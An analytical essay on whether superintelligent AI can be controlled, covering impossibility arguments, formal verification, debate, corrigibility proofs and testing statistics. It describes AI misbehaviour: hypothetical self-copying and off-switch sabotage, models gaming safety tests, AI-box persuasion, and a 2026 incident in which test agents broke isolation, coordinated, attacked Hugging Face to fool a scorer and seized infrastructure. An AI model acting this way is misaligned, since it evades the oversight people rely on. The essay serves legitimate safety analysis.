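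The best answer to this is that an AI, unlike the rain that fills a dam, could look for something its controls can't handle. To keep running, it might copy itself to another computer, persuade the operator not to act or damage the off switch, and each might require a different countermeasure. Haider describes an attempt to avoid the problem by making an AI indifferent to whether people shut it down. Such an AI has no reason to resist, but it also has no reason to make even a small sacrifice to keep the switch working, so it might build successors without a switch.

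People would have to block every such route, but nobody knows how many there are, and Ashby's law gives no way to count them. But *Cybernetics • Requisite Variety* reproduces a game from Ashby's textbook in which the regulator can force the outcome it wants, whatever its opponent chooses first. The law is a reason to design an AI so that people are in that regulator's position, but it doesn't establish whether that is possible.

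Yampolskiy also quotes a passage on controllers that learn about disturbances only through their own errors. Ashby (1991), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications*, a reprint of a 1958 paper, argued that such controllers can never be completely successful. A thermostat that kept a room at exactly 20 degrees would never detect a change in temperature, so it would have no signal to turn on the heating. Real thermostats work well because a room that is half a degree too cold does no harm. This is a good argument against relying on correcting errors after they happen if the first could be fatal, but people can also inspect or restrict an AI before it makes an error.

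### Must a controller contain a model?

Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant later proved a related theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). They showed that a regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must match the structure of whatever it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that people would need a model of a superintelligence to control it. He argues that they can't model something so much more intelligent than themselves, and therefore can't control it.

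However, the theorem covers only regulators that are as successful and as simple as possible. A night watchman who sometimes walks past the same door twice and may miss the occasional burglar is neither, but he can still keep a warehouse reasonably safe. The theorem doesn't establish how much of a model someone needs for control that is merely good enough.

The "model" can also be very crude. The proof requires only that the regulator's response depend on the state of the system in a fixed way, and many states may call for the same response. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above 20 meets this requirement, though it contains no model of the room in the ordinary sense. Likewise, a guard who opens the gate only to people with a pass doesn't need to understand what they are thinking. But he does need to recognise forged passes, and a superintelligence might be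 very good at forging them.

Yampolskiy also cites a result from physics. David Wolpert proved, using a strict mathematical definition of control, that "no two distinguishable devices can control each other". At most, this would rule out people and an AI each controlling the other. It doesn't imply that the AI would be the one in control.

### Machines that make their own parts

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, and Remmelt Ellen, whom he mentored, argue for a much stronger conclusion. They think that a sufficiently independent AI would eventually kill everyone, even if its makers had given it friendly aims. Their argument concerns machinery that learns, maintains itself and produces its own parts without human help:

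1. Parts wear out, so the machinery has to keep making new ones. It also keeps changing its code as it learns.
2. Some parts and pieces of code happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help them to last or to be copied. These become more common, as in natural selection, without anyone intending it.
3. The machinery can detect and correct only a small share of its own effects, but selection acts on all of them. Control therefore can't hold selection back.
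4. Machines thrive in conditions that people can't survive. Making computer chips, for example, takes extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals.
5. Over time, the machinery therefore makes the Earth suitable for itself and lethal to people. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

In an online discussion of the argument, a critic agreed that this pressure would exist but not that it must always determine the outcome. He pointed out that most Hindus in India have long refused to eat cows, although cows are a convenient source of food. An intelligent species can evidently resist a material incentive for many generations, and a civilisation of AIs might do the same. He also found it easy to imagine simple worlds where an intelligent system manages the selection among its own parts. If such worlds are possible, whether a system could do this in ours is a question of fact rather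 than logic.

Ellen answered that 4,000 years of Hinduism is short on an evolutionary timescale, and that cows need almost the same conditions as people. He added that restraint among the machines would have to be practically universal, because any group that abandoned it could keep growing at people's expense. These are good reasons to doubt the restraint would last, but they don't prove it must fail.

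The weakest step is the third. A controller that can't correct most effects may still be able to correct the dangerous ones. The cells in an animal's body mutate and compete, and those that divide faster become more common, which is how cancer begins. If step 3 were right, larger animals should be far worse at preventing cancer, since they have more cells to control. But a bowhead whale has roughly a thousand times as many cells as a person and can live for 200 years. Evidently whales have evolved better defences. This shows that a system with more parts isn't always harder to control, though it doesn't prove that machines could do as well.

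The critic suggested an engineering solution, which was to use many safeguards that would all have to fail at once. If each of ten independent safeguards had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given century, the chance of all ten failing would be 0.01^10, or one in 10^20. Ellen objected that this works for aircraft because engineers know what they are protecting, while learning machinery would keep changing into something its safeguards were not designed for. One such change could defeat all ten at once. If the chance of this were one in 1,000 each century, the total risk per century would be at least that high, however many safeguards of the same kind people added.

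Ellen told another participant that the burden of proof was on him, because he was in effect claiming that people could engineer away a risk of extinction. But Ellen was trying to prove a conclusion from premises, and someone who doubts a premise doesn't have to prove the opposite. It would be fair to demand proof from a company that wanted to build such machinery. When the first critic said that the argument showed at most a practical problem, Ellen replied that this would be reason enough to restrict AI, in which case he doesn't need the stronger claim that control is impossible.

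The argument also doesn't cover a superintelligence that depends on people to run its factories and power stations, because such an AI is not self-sufficient. Ellen expects companies to replace their workers until the whole chain of production runs without people. This is a prediction about the economy, so it counts against the practical claim but not the possibility claim.

### Uncontrollable by definition

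Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, tries to do without any such predictions. He argues that there is no possible world in which people control a superintelligence. His ten steps come down to four:

1. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human.
2. If humans had solved the control problem, at least one of them could limit what a superintelligence does.
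3. Anyone who can limit what a superintelligence does is at least as intelligent as it is.
4. That human would therefore be at least as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts the first step.

The argument depends on its third step, which is not part of the definition. Rudnick acknowledges that this step is false of minds in general. His example is a fungus that makes infected ants climb a plant and bite into a leaf, where it grows out of their bodies and spreads. The fungus controls the ants without being more intelligent than they are. He therefore restricts the third step to superintelligences, and suggests that beyond some threshold only an equal or greater intelligence can impose limits. But he admits that nobody knows why superintelligences should be different in this way.

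Rudnick supports the step by comparing control to a game of chess against AlphaZero, which no human can beat. In a fair game, he argues, the more intelligent player wins. He concedes that a person might beat AlphaZero by taking days over each move while the program had only minutes, but he counts this as cheating. In the real world, he says, the only rules are the laws of physics. But those laws allow a developer to limit a computer's time, inspect its memory or switch it off before it has made a move. A competent club player would beat AlphaZero if the program started with only a king. Intelligence alone doesn't decide a contest, and people would start this one with the advantage of having designed their opponent.

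They might not keep that advantage for long. Rudnick describes two games in which Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and talked to a human gatekeeper by text. Each gatekeeper stood to win ten dollars by keeping him in, and both let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. These games are good evidence that a human gatekeeper is a weak point, but they don't show that every gatekeeper would give in, and they didn't test boxes that no gatekeeper can open.

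Rudnick considers two further objections. Developers might give an AI a goal before it became superintelligent, and it would then have reason to keep that goal. Alternatively, a superintelligence might agree to the limits people asked for. He replies that neither would be "significant" control, because a significant limit must result from human intervention and last as long as the AI does. An AI could withdraw its consent at any time, and a cosmic ray could alter a bit in its memory and change even a goal it wanted to keep.

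This reply changes what he set out to prove. A limit that might not last could still last. If, in some possible world, the cosmic ray never strikes and the AI keeps its goal until the end, people have significantly limited a superintelligence by his own definition. They have also limited one for as long as it exists if they run it with no outside connections, on a battery chosen to last ten seconds. Neither case would reassure anyone planning to build a superintelligence, but either is enough to refute a claim about every possible world.

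Demanding a guarantee doesn't help Rudnick either, because cosmic rays can also disrupt the inventions of more intelligent designers. He allows that a "super-superintelligence" could control an ordinary superintelligence. But if significant control has to rule out every accident, this controller would probably fail too, and the failure would have nothing to do with a difference in intelligence.

### Can the less intelligent control the more intelligent?

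Many people share the intuition behind Rudnick's third step. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the remark that people control tigers by being smarter, not stronger, and so might lose control if something smarter came along. The example shows that greater intelligence can be enough for control, but not that it is necessary.

Institutions seem to provide the clearest counterexamples. During the Second World War, General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, ran the project to build the atomic bomb. Many of his physicists understood the bomb far better than he did, but he decided where they worked, whom they could talk to and how much they could spend. However, any gap in intelligence between him and them was much smaller than the gap between a tiger and a person. He also had the army behind him, and most of the physicists wanted the project to succeed. Even so, one of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed secrets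 to the Soviet Union, and the authorities took years to catch him. A government can survive a failure like that, but people might not survive a comparable failure with a superintelligence.

Parents and infants are a more extreme case. A baby can't speak or outwit anyone, yet its parents get up at night when it cries. The baby influences its parents but doesn't control them in the sense used here, because they decide what it eats and where it lives, and it can't overrule them. The baby is safe because its parents care about it, so the comparison is better evidence that alignment is possible than that control is. Evolution had millions of years to produce parental care, and babies whose parents neglected them left fewer descendants. Nobody knows how to give an AI a similar attachment to people, or how to make sure it would last.

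Economists study a third kind of case, the principal-agent problem, in which one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who may know more and want something else. For example, patients rely on surgeons, and shareholders rely on managers. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who treats control of a superintelligence as a problem of this kind. In his analysis, the problem arises when the AI has different interests from the person who switches it on, is more powerful than that person, and wants more resources than someone with that person's power can hold. None of these conditions concerns intelligence. He adds that an AI would face the same problem if it switched on an AI more powerful than itself.

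People often manage these relationships well even when their agents know more than they do. A surgeon who operates carelessly can lose her licence, and a manager who steals can go to prison. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Rudnick cites, doubts that such penalties would work on an AI, because it could keep copies of itself in many places and so would have little to fear from prison or death. But developers have an advantage over employers, because they can test many copies of an AI before deploying it and can examine its insides, though they don't yet understand much of what they find there.

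A patient who can't judge a surgeon's advice can also ask a second surgeon. People could have one AI check another's work, and computer scientists have proved that a weak judge can sometimes verify the claims of a far stronger prover. But a second opinion is valuable partly because the second surgeon has no reason to protect the first. Two copies of the same AI might share hidden aims, which would give each a reason to approve the other's work.

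## Could anyone prove that a superintelligence will stay under control?

Refuting the arguments that control is impossible doesn't prove that people could control any particular superintelligence. A developer who wanted to prove this would need the same four things as an engineer who wants to prove that an insulin pump will never give an overdose:

- A specification: the pump never delivers more than ten units in an hour.
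- A model of the system: the text of the program that runs the pump.
- A model of the world: each electrical pulse makes the motor push out 0.1 units.
- A derivation: a chain of logical steps from the program's text to the conclusion that it never sends more than 100 pulses in an hour, and so never delivers more than ten units.

Even if the proof is flawless, a patient could still die, because ten units may be too many for a small child, the factory may have installed an older version of the program, or a faulty motor may push out twice as much per pulse as it should. A similar proof for a superintelligence would need a specification that covers every way of losing control, would probably have to apply to a huge trained network, and would need a model of the world that includes people.

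### Guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed to control AI using two facts about mathematics. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one. People could therefore have an AI they don't trust write a program and a proof that the program meets their specification. A small, simple checker would then verify the proof. George Necula developed this approach, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s.

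Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the idea to machines. Computer chips would run only programs that came with a proof, and DNA synthesisers would make only molecules that came with one. A terrorist who wanted an AI to design and spread a virus would then face a separate barrier at each stage, from the design software to the drones.

Their subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI". They argue that if no proof of safety exists, a malicious AI will very likely find a weakness and exploit it. But a system can be safe without anyone having proved it, just as Goldbach's conjecture can be true without a proof. Their claim that this is the only path that *guarantees* safety is easier to defend, though it is close to being true by definition.

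The following year, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including Tegmark, Omohundro, Bengio and Russell, turned the idea into a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They define a "guaranteed safe" system as one with a specification, a model of the world and a verifier that provides a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification, so they are asking for bounded-risk control. They put the burden of proof on developers once a system is risky or capable enough.

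They rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and automated searches for inputs that make the system misbehave are levels 4 and 5. A level 9 verifier gives a sound limit on the probability of failure, and a level 10 verifier also gives a proof that people can read and check. They think strong guarantees require at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

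They give two reasons for not relying on tests alone. First, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. Second, they credit a better theoretical understanding of engineering with making bridges safer. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas fewer than 0.4 per cent now fail per decade. However, engineers learned a good deal of that theory from bridges that fell down.

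### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that specifications become harder to write as an AI's work becomes more open-ended. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Telling a man to take up cycling could harm him, depending on his heart, the traffic and whether he wears a helmet. Developers could instead specify something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints. But a powerful AI trying to reduce complaints might make it hard to complain.

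A specification can also go out of date. In an example from Großmann, an AI helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target, which seems harmless. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same help becomes dangerous. Nobody could have mentioned this pathogen in a specification written beforehand.

The best reply is to use narrower specifications that don't require a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips with a remote off switch. These would also be useful against a superintelligence, though a synthesiser that rejects every pathogen on a list might still make a new one that a superintelligence had invented.

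In the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a software developer explained the remaining difficulty. He thought programmers could prove that their code does what they want, even under attack. But the program might send a series of ordinary requests to a database on the internet and happen to trigger a bug that nobody knew about. To prove in advance that this will never happen, the programmers would need to know everything that could go wrong in everyone else's systems. They could forbid the program to affect anything outside itself, but then it would be useless.

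Omohundro answered that he had the narrower aim of protecting people's infrastructure from attacks by AI, for example by proving that a device never leaks its cryptographic keys. Another participant objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure underground or in space, where the protected machines couldn't stop it. Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem. His long-term solution requires all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure, so people everywhere would have to agree to build it and prevent anyone from building anything else.

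### Can anyone model the physical world?

Andrew Dickson's post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) prompted this discussion. His main objection is that mathematical proofs are about symbols, while people want guarantees about physical events. He points to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to show that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults. They had not proved that the rover would land safely, or even that the software would keep working if a transistor was defective.

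About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for around 20 per cent of the risk. If verification removed all of that risk and nothing else changed, the failure rate would fall from 50 to 40 per cent, which would be a real improvement but far from a guarantee of success.

Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that scientists would have to simulate a new virus and a person's body for years to predict precisely what the virus would do to that person. In 2022, the most advanced simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. In a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proposals of this kind require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

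One of Dickson's readers called this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed machines that can't make *certain* pathogens. A machine can compare a DNA sequence with a list without simulating anyone's body. The reader is right about that proposal, but Dickson's objection still applies to any guarantee that an AI will cause no harm at all. Proving that a superintelligence is safe requires a guarantee much closer to that.

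*On Controllability of AI* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worried that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary experience. Omohundro's argument is probably stronger, since any revision is likely to concern black holes or the early universe rather than computers and people. But knowing the laws doesn't mean being able to calculate what follows from them. Another participant doubted that someone who knew only the fundamental theory, and had never seen water freeze, could predict in detail how it freezes under pressure.

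Dalrymple and colleagues don't think the model has to be that detailed. It can include its own uncertainty, and it can allow for every way a person might behave instead of predicting what they will do. They also show that errors in the model weaken the guarantee more as the proof covers more steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*.

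They also argue that a dangerous AI would have to make complicated plans that reliably work, so if such an AI is possible, an accurate enough model of the world must be possible too. However, an attacker needs to understand much less than a defender does. A burglar only has to know about one unlocked window, while the owner has to know about all of them. The AI's model might also be as hard to understand as the AI itself.

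Even if the model is perfect, the machine people actually have may not match it. If a company supplies a DNA synthesiser with a proof of safety, the buyer can check the proof but can't easily check that every wire in the machine matches it. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require continuous physical inspections. Hackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware, for example by reading one part of a memory chip so often that the neighbouring bits change.

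### Can anyone verify a neural network?

Mathematicians can prove things about neural networks if the networks are small enough. In 2017 computer scientists verified several properties of 300-neuron networks designed to keep aircraft from colliding. Later tools can handle much bigger networks that classify images, but mostly for narrow properties, such as that slightly altering a particular photograph won't change its label. Nobody has proved anything comparable to "never deceives its users" about a large language model. Such a proof would need a more precise definition of deception than anyone has.

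Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect anyone to prove that a superintelligence will stay under control. They think the insides of language models are "far too messy" for easy verification, and that the powerful programs people eventually run will generally not be neural networks. An AI would discover how to do something, and people would use other tools to extract the method and turn it into ordinary code. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small success in which his group took a network that had learned to add numbers, automatically converted its method into a short program, and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those the network had never seen.

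Addition is an unusually favourable case, because it has a short exact definition and a short method. It's not clear that the ability to diagnose an illness or negotiate a contract can be reduced to a program that anyone could verify. Hatfield-Dodds added that verified tools would not be competitive with generally capable AI. He favoured building them, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

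People could instead leave the network as it is and verify what it produces. A "gatekeeper" would allow an action only if the AI supplied a proof that it met the specification, much as Melo and colleagues' judge examines each output. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this arrangement, and it largely answers the objection that networks are too messy. But it requires predicting what the action would do in the world and determining whether that would be harmful, so it depends even more heavily on the specification and the model of the world.

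### Verified software in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, has been trying to put these ideas into practice since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began under Dalrymple. The programme set out to show that AI could be useful in safety-critical work with mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

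ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the programme gave up its plan to develop specialised AI systems in November 2025 because general ones were improving so quickly. In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 statement of the programme's aims, Ammann, now its director, writes that it moved the £18 million for this work into tools for modelling and verification. She adds that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

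Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because verification has worked best there. When CSER disputed Alfonseca and colleagues, it cited the proof of an operating system called seL4. In a project for the American military, hired attackers spent a long time trying to break into vehicles, including a helicopter, that used seL4 and other verified parts. Ammann reports that the verified parts withstood the attacks. The proofs concerned the helicopter's software, so they didn't guarantee that its pilot wouldn't crash.

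The main obstacle to verification has been the labor required. The core of seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, and verifying it took roughly 20 person-years. AI can now write code much faster than people verified seL4. Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line program for biologists, a job that would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. At seL4's rate, verifying 16,000 lines would take about 37 person-years.

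AI may also be able to write the proofs. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, in 2020 an AI system could prove 56.5 per cent of the theorems in a standard collection, and by 2022 another could prove 82.6 per cent. ARIA is building tools for many AI agents to write programs and proofs together. The agents would also look for certificates, which are hard to find but easy to check. For a controller that keeps a power grid stable, the certificate could be a formula for a quantity that falls at every step until the grid settles, like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

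If this works, the derivation will take much less work, but it will help less with the specification. Ammann expects people to spend more of their effort on checking specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. She also says that how much the programme can use AI still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is. One of her open questions is whether to assume that the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. That assumption is reasonable for a programme meant to produce better software, but someone trying to prove that people will keep control of AI can't take it for granted.

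### Weak judges and strong provers

All of this relies on a weak checker being able to verify the work of a much stronger mind. An ordinary proof is the simplest case, but computer scientists have found that a judge who can ask questions can verify far more. Suppose a colour-blind judge has two balls that look the same to her, and someone claims that they have different colours. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to him again and asks whether she did. He can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same he can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Being cleverer would not improve those odds, so she can test his claim without being able to see the colours herself.

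Computer scientists call this kind of questioning an interactive proof. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that it lets a judge with an ordinary computer and a source of random numbers check the answer to any question that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if finding the answer would take longer than the age of the universe. The judge may be fooled, but she can make the chance as small as she likes by asking more questions.

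Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei applied a related idea to AI in 2018. In their proposal, two AIs debate in front of a human judge. Suppose one AI states the total of a list of about a million numbers, and the other says the total is wrong. The first must then state the total for each half of the list. The judge checks that the two add up to the original total, and the second AI chooses the half it says is wrong. They repeat this with that half, and after 20 rounds only one number is left, which the judge looks up. If the original total was wrong, at least one half must be wrong at every round, so the second AI can always win by choosing a half that is wrong. If the original total was right, the first AI can always defend it.

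These results depend on several conditions:

- The question has an exact answer, and the judge can settle the last step without making a mistake.
- In an interactive proof, the other side can't know the judge's random choices before giving the answers that they are meant to test. The man could cheat if he saw the coin before he answered.
- In a debate, the honest side is able to find the mistake.
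- The debaters really are opponents. If both want the judge to accept the wrong total, the critic can simply choose the half that is correct.
- The AI can influence the judge only through its answers. It doesn't threaten, bribe or manipulate her.

Researchers have made the most progress on the third condition. The 2018 theorem assumed debaters with practically unlimited computing power. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras showed in 2023 that for many questions an honest debater needs only a realistic amount, even against an opponent with vastly more. A dishonest debater could still break an argument into so many steps that nobody could find the flawed one. In 2025 the same three researchers published a form of debate in which the honest side can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. This method works only if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny errors in the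 estimates of how likely each step is to be true.

In a 2025 conference paper, Noga Amit and colleagues trained a model to prove its answers to a checker. They tested it on finding the largest number that divides two others. For 84 and 30, the model can support the answer 6 with the equation 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. Anything that divides both 84 and 30 must then also divide 6, so no larger number can divide both. A sound checker will never accept a wrong answer, though the model may fail to prove some of its correct ones.

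A judge without help is much worse off. Großmann reports that Ball and colleagues (2026) constructed language models for which no efficient filter could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. So a weak overseer has much better prospects if the AI must justify its actions, or if a rival has a reason to point out mistakes.

It is much less clear how to use these methods to decide whether a plan would leave people in control. Debaters can narrow a disagreement about a sum to a single number, but nobody has shown how to break this question into steps that a person can judge reliably. Weaker overseers might still do well in practice where the theorems don't apply, and experiments can measure how well they do.

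### Provable corrigibility

A developer might avoid having to specify everything people value by specifying only that the AI lets people correct it. AI researchers call this corrigibility. A corrigible AI does its job until people press its shutdown button, and then it shuts down. It doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and it builds only successors that also obey the button.

Nayebi (2025) begins *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* with an impossibility result. He considers an AI that only maximises a single total reward, in situations where shutting down earns it nothing from then on and tampering with its reward earns it more than any honest work could. He proves that no choice of reward makes the AI corrigible in every such situation.

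He therefore gives the AI five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward it for:

1. waiting for a person's permission,
2. keeping the off switch working,
3. telling the truth,
4. avoiding actions with large or irreversible effects,
5. doing its task well.

The weights ensure that success at the task can never make up for breaking the safety rules. For example, if acting without permission loses the AI 100 points and can gain it at most 90 elsewhere, it does best by waiting. Nayebi proves that in a simple one-round game, an AI that maximises the combined score always waits, tells the truth and leaves the switch alone.

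This is less surprising than it sounds, since he gave the AI its highest-priority reward for waiting. The harder question is whether developers could train an AI that really has these priorities. Nayebi allows for imperfect training, and proves that in the one-round game

P(failure) ≤ *C*(ε₁ + 4ε₂).

Here ε₁ is how far the AI falls short of the best possible plan, ε₂ is the largest error in the scores it has learned, and *C* depends on the weights. Nayebi also extends the guarantee to many rounds and to AIs that create other AIs. But because ε₂ covers every situation the game allows, including those that never came up in training, nobody can find it just by measuring the error in a sample. He acknowledges that the remaining problem is to gather good enough data and make sure that what the AI learns carries over to new cases.

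He also proves that a corrigible AI may do more harm than good, and that a beneficial one may not be corrigible. His design guarantees that people will be no worse off on average, but only if they switch the AI off whenever they should expect its action to do more harm than stopping it. With a superintelligence, they might not be able to tell. The AI would have to tell the truth, but it could still mislead them without saying anything false.

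Finally, Nayebi considers an attacker who can modify the AI. He proves that no algorithm can determine, for every modified AI, whether it will ever stop being corrigible, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem. The question is decidable over a limited number of steps, and an auditor can check it fairly quickly with a randomised test. The developer can then prove that the AI passed without revealing how it works. Such an audit is worth having, but people would have to repeat it for as long as they used the AI.

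### What if the proof is wrong?

Suppose somebody did publish a proof that the chance of losing control of a certain superintelligence was one in a billion. It would be a mistake to conclude that the risk really was one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of a catastrophe *if the argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

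P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

If there is a one in a thousand chance that the proof is flawed, and a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it is, the result is

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in ten thousand. This is 100,000 times the published figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the proof is wrong. A proof that the risk was zero would give practically the same result.

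One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Programmers used a standard Java search routine for nine years before anyone noticed that it failed on very long lists. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance that physicists had overlooked something was surely much greater.

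A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but that may not make the proof much less likely to be flawed. Ord and colleagues distinguish three things that have to be right: the background theory, the model and the calculations. Suppose, for illustration, that the theory has a 99.9 per cent chance of being adequate, the model 99 per cent and the calculations 99.9 per cent. The chance of a flaw somewhere is then about 1.2 per cent. Checking the calculations perfectly reduces it only to about 1.1 per cent, because most of the risk comes from the model.

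The 10 per cent is also open to dispute, because a hostile superintelligence might look for mistakes in the proof. A collider has no such adversary, so it would probably still be harmless if physicists had made a mistake in their safety argument. If a flaw in the proof made loss of control 50 per cent likely, the overall risk would be about one in 2,000.

A second argument can greatly reduce the risk if it is independent of the first. If two proofs each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the original 10 per cent risk falls to about one in ten million. But two proofs that use the same specification are not independent. If the specification has a one in 10,000 chance of leaving out something vital, the risk is at least one in 100,000, however many proofs people derive from it.

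## What can tests and incidents with today's systems show?

A developer who has no proof of control can still run an AI many times and count how often it misbehaves. Nobody has a superintelligence to test, so these counts come from weaker systems. They show how well people control those systems with today's methods, but the two sides disagree about whether the results carry over to superintelligence.

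### How many tests would be enough?

Suppose a company gives an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) 1,000 tasks, and it never exceeds its permissions. Its failure rate might still be above zero, because the company may have been lucky. If the agent has a chance *p* of failing at each task, and the tasks are independent, it gets through *n* tasks without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To see how high *p* could reasonably be, statisticians look for the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

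(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if an agent completes 1,000 tasks without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3 per cent. A failure rate at that bound would mean about 3,000 failures in a million tasks.

Testers need about three million trials without a failure to bound the failure rate at one in a million, or about 4.7 million trials if one fails. This is feasible for short tasks. A company running 30,000 copies of a model at a time could finish three million ten-minute trials in about 17 hours. But if each trial took a week, three million would take nearly two years, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

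The bound also applies only to the agent the company tested, so it no longer applies if the company retrains that agent or gives it new tools.

Tests can also miss failures that occur only under new conditions. A car that hasn't skidded in 1,000 drives on dry roads may still skid on ice, and another million drives on dry roads wouldn't reveal that.

A system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. However many tests those cars passed, they would still have polluted more on the road. An AI might do something similar without anyone programming it to. Großmann describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained language models on texts about how safety tests work. The models then refused more harmful requests on such tests, so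 their scores may have made them look safer than they were. A superintelligence that wanted to escape would have a much stronger reason to pass than these models had.

Developers can also mislead themselves by testing new versions of a model until one passes. Suppose a test has a 90 per cent chance of catching any unsafe model. If a company tests up to ten unsafe versions and releases the first one that passes, there is a 65 per cent chance that it will release an unsafe model.

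### The Hugging Face incident

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Over the next five days, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to do either.

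These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. This was far too much for them to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

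Many of the agents in the test had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. They believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers that came from cheating, so they set out to fool it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. But the scorer did not check for such cheating. As OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out, the agents did all this without improving their scores.

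The incident shows how badly the rule of three can mislead. If the 1,200 agents had really been isolated, they would have provided 1,200 independent trials. But after one agent set up a message board, each agent that misbehaved made it more likely that others would too.

The misbehaviour also occurred mostly under a few conditions. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, so on average each came up about 47 times as often as one of the other 700. A company that tested its agents only on solvable tasks would have missed most of the misbehaviour.

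### How each side reads the incident

Stuart Russell calls the incident a "significant loss of control" and points out that the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* reports that he asked AI developers how people could "retain power forever" over entities far more powerful than themselves.

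OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", but its technical report also describes it as an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of events. The company had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it was not running its monitors of the agents' written reasoning on these tests. It later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make the models more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during this test. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

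These claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them after improving its monitor with knowledge of what had happened. A monitor adjusted after an incident will probably detect that incident. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the joint report, that the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the investigators' remit.

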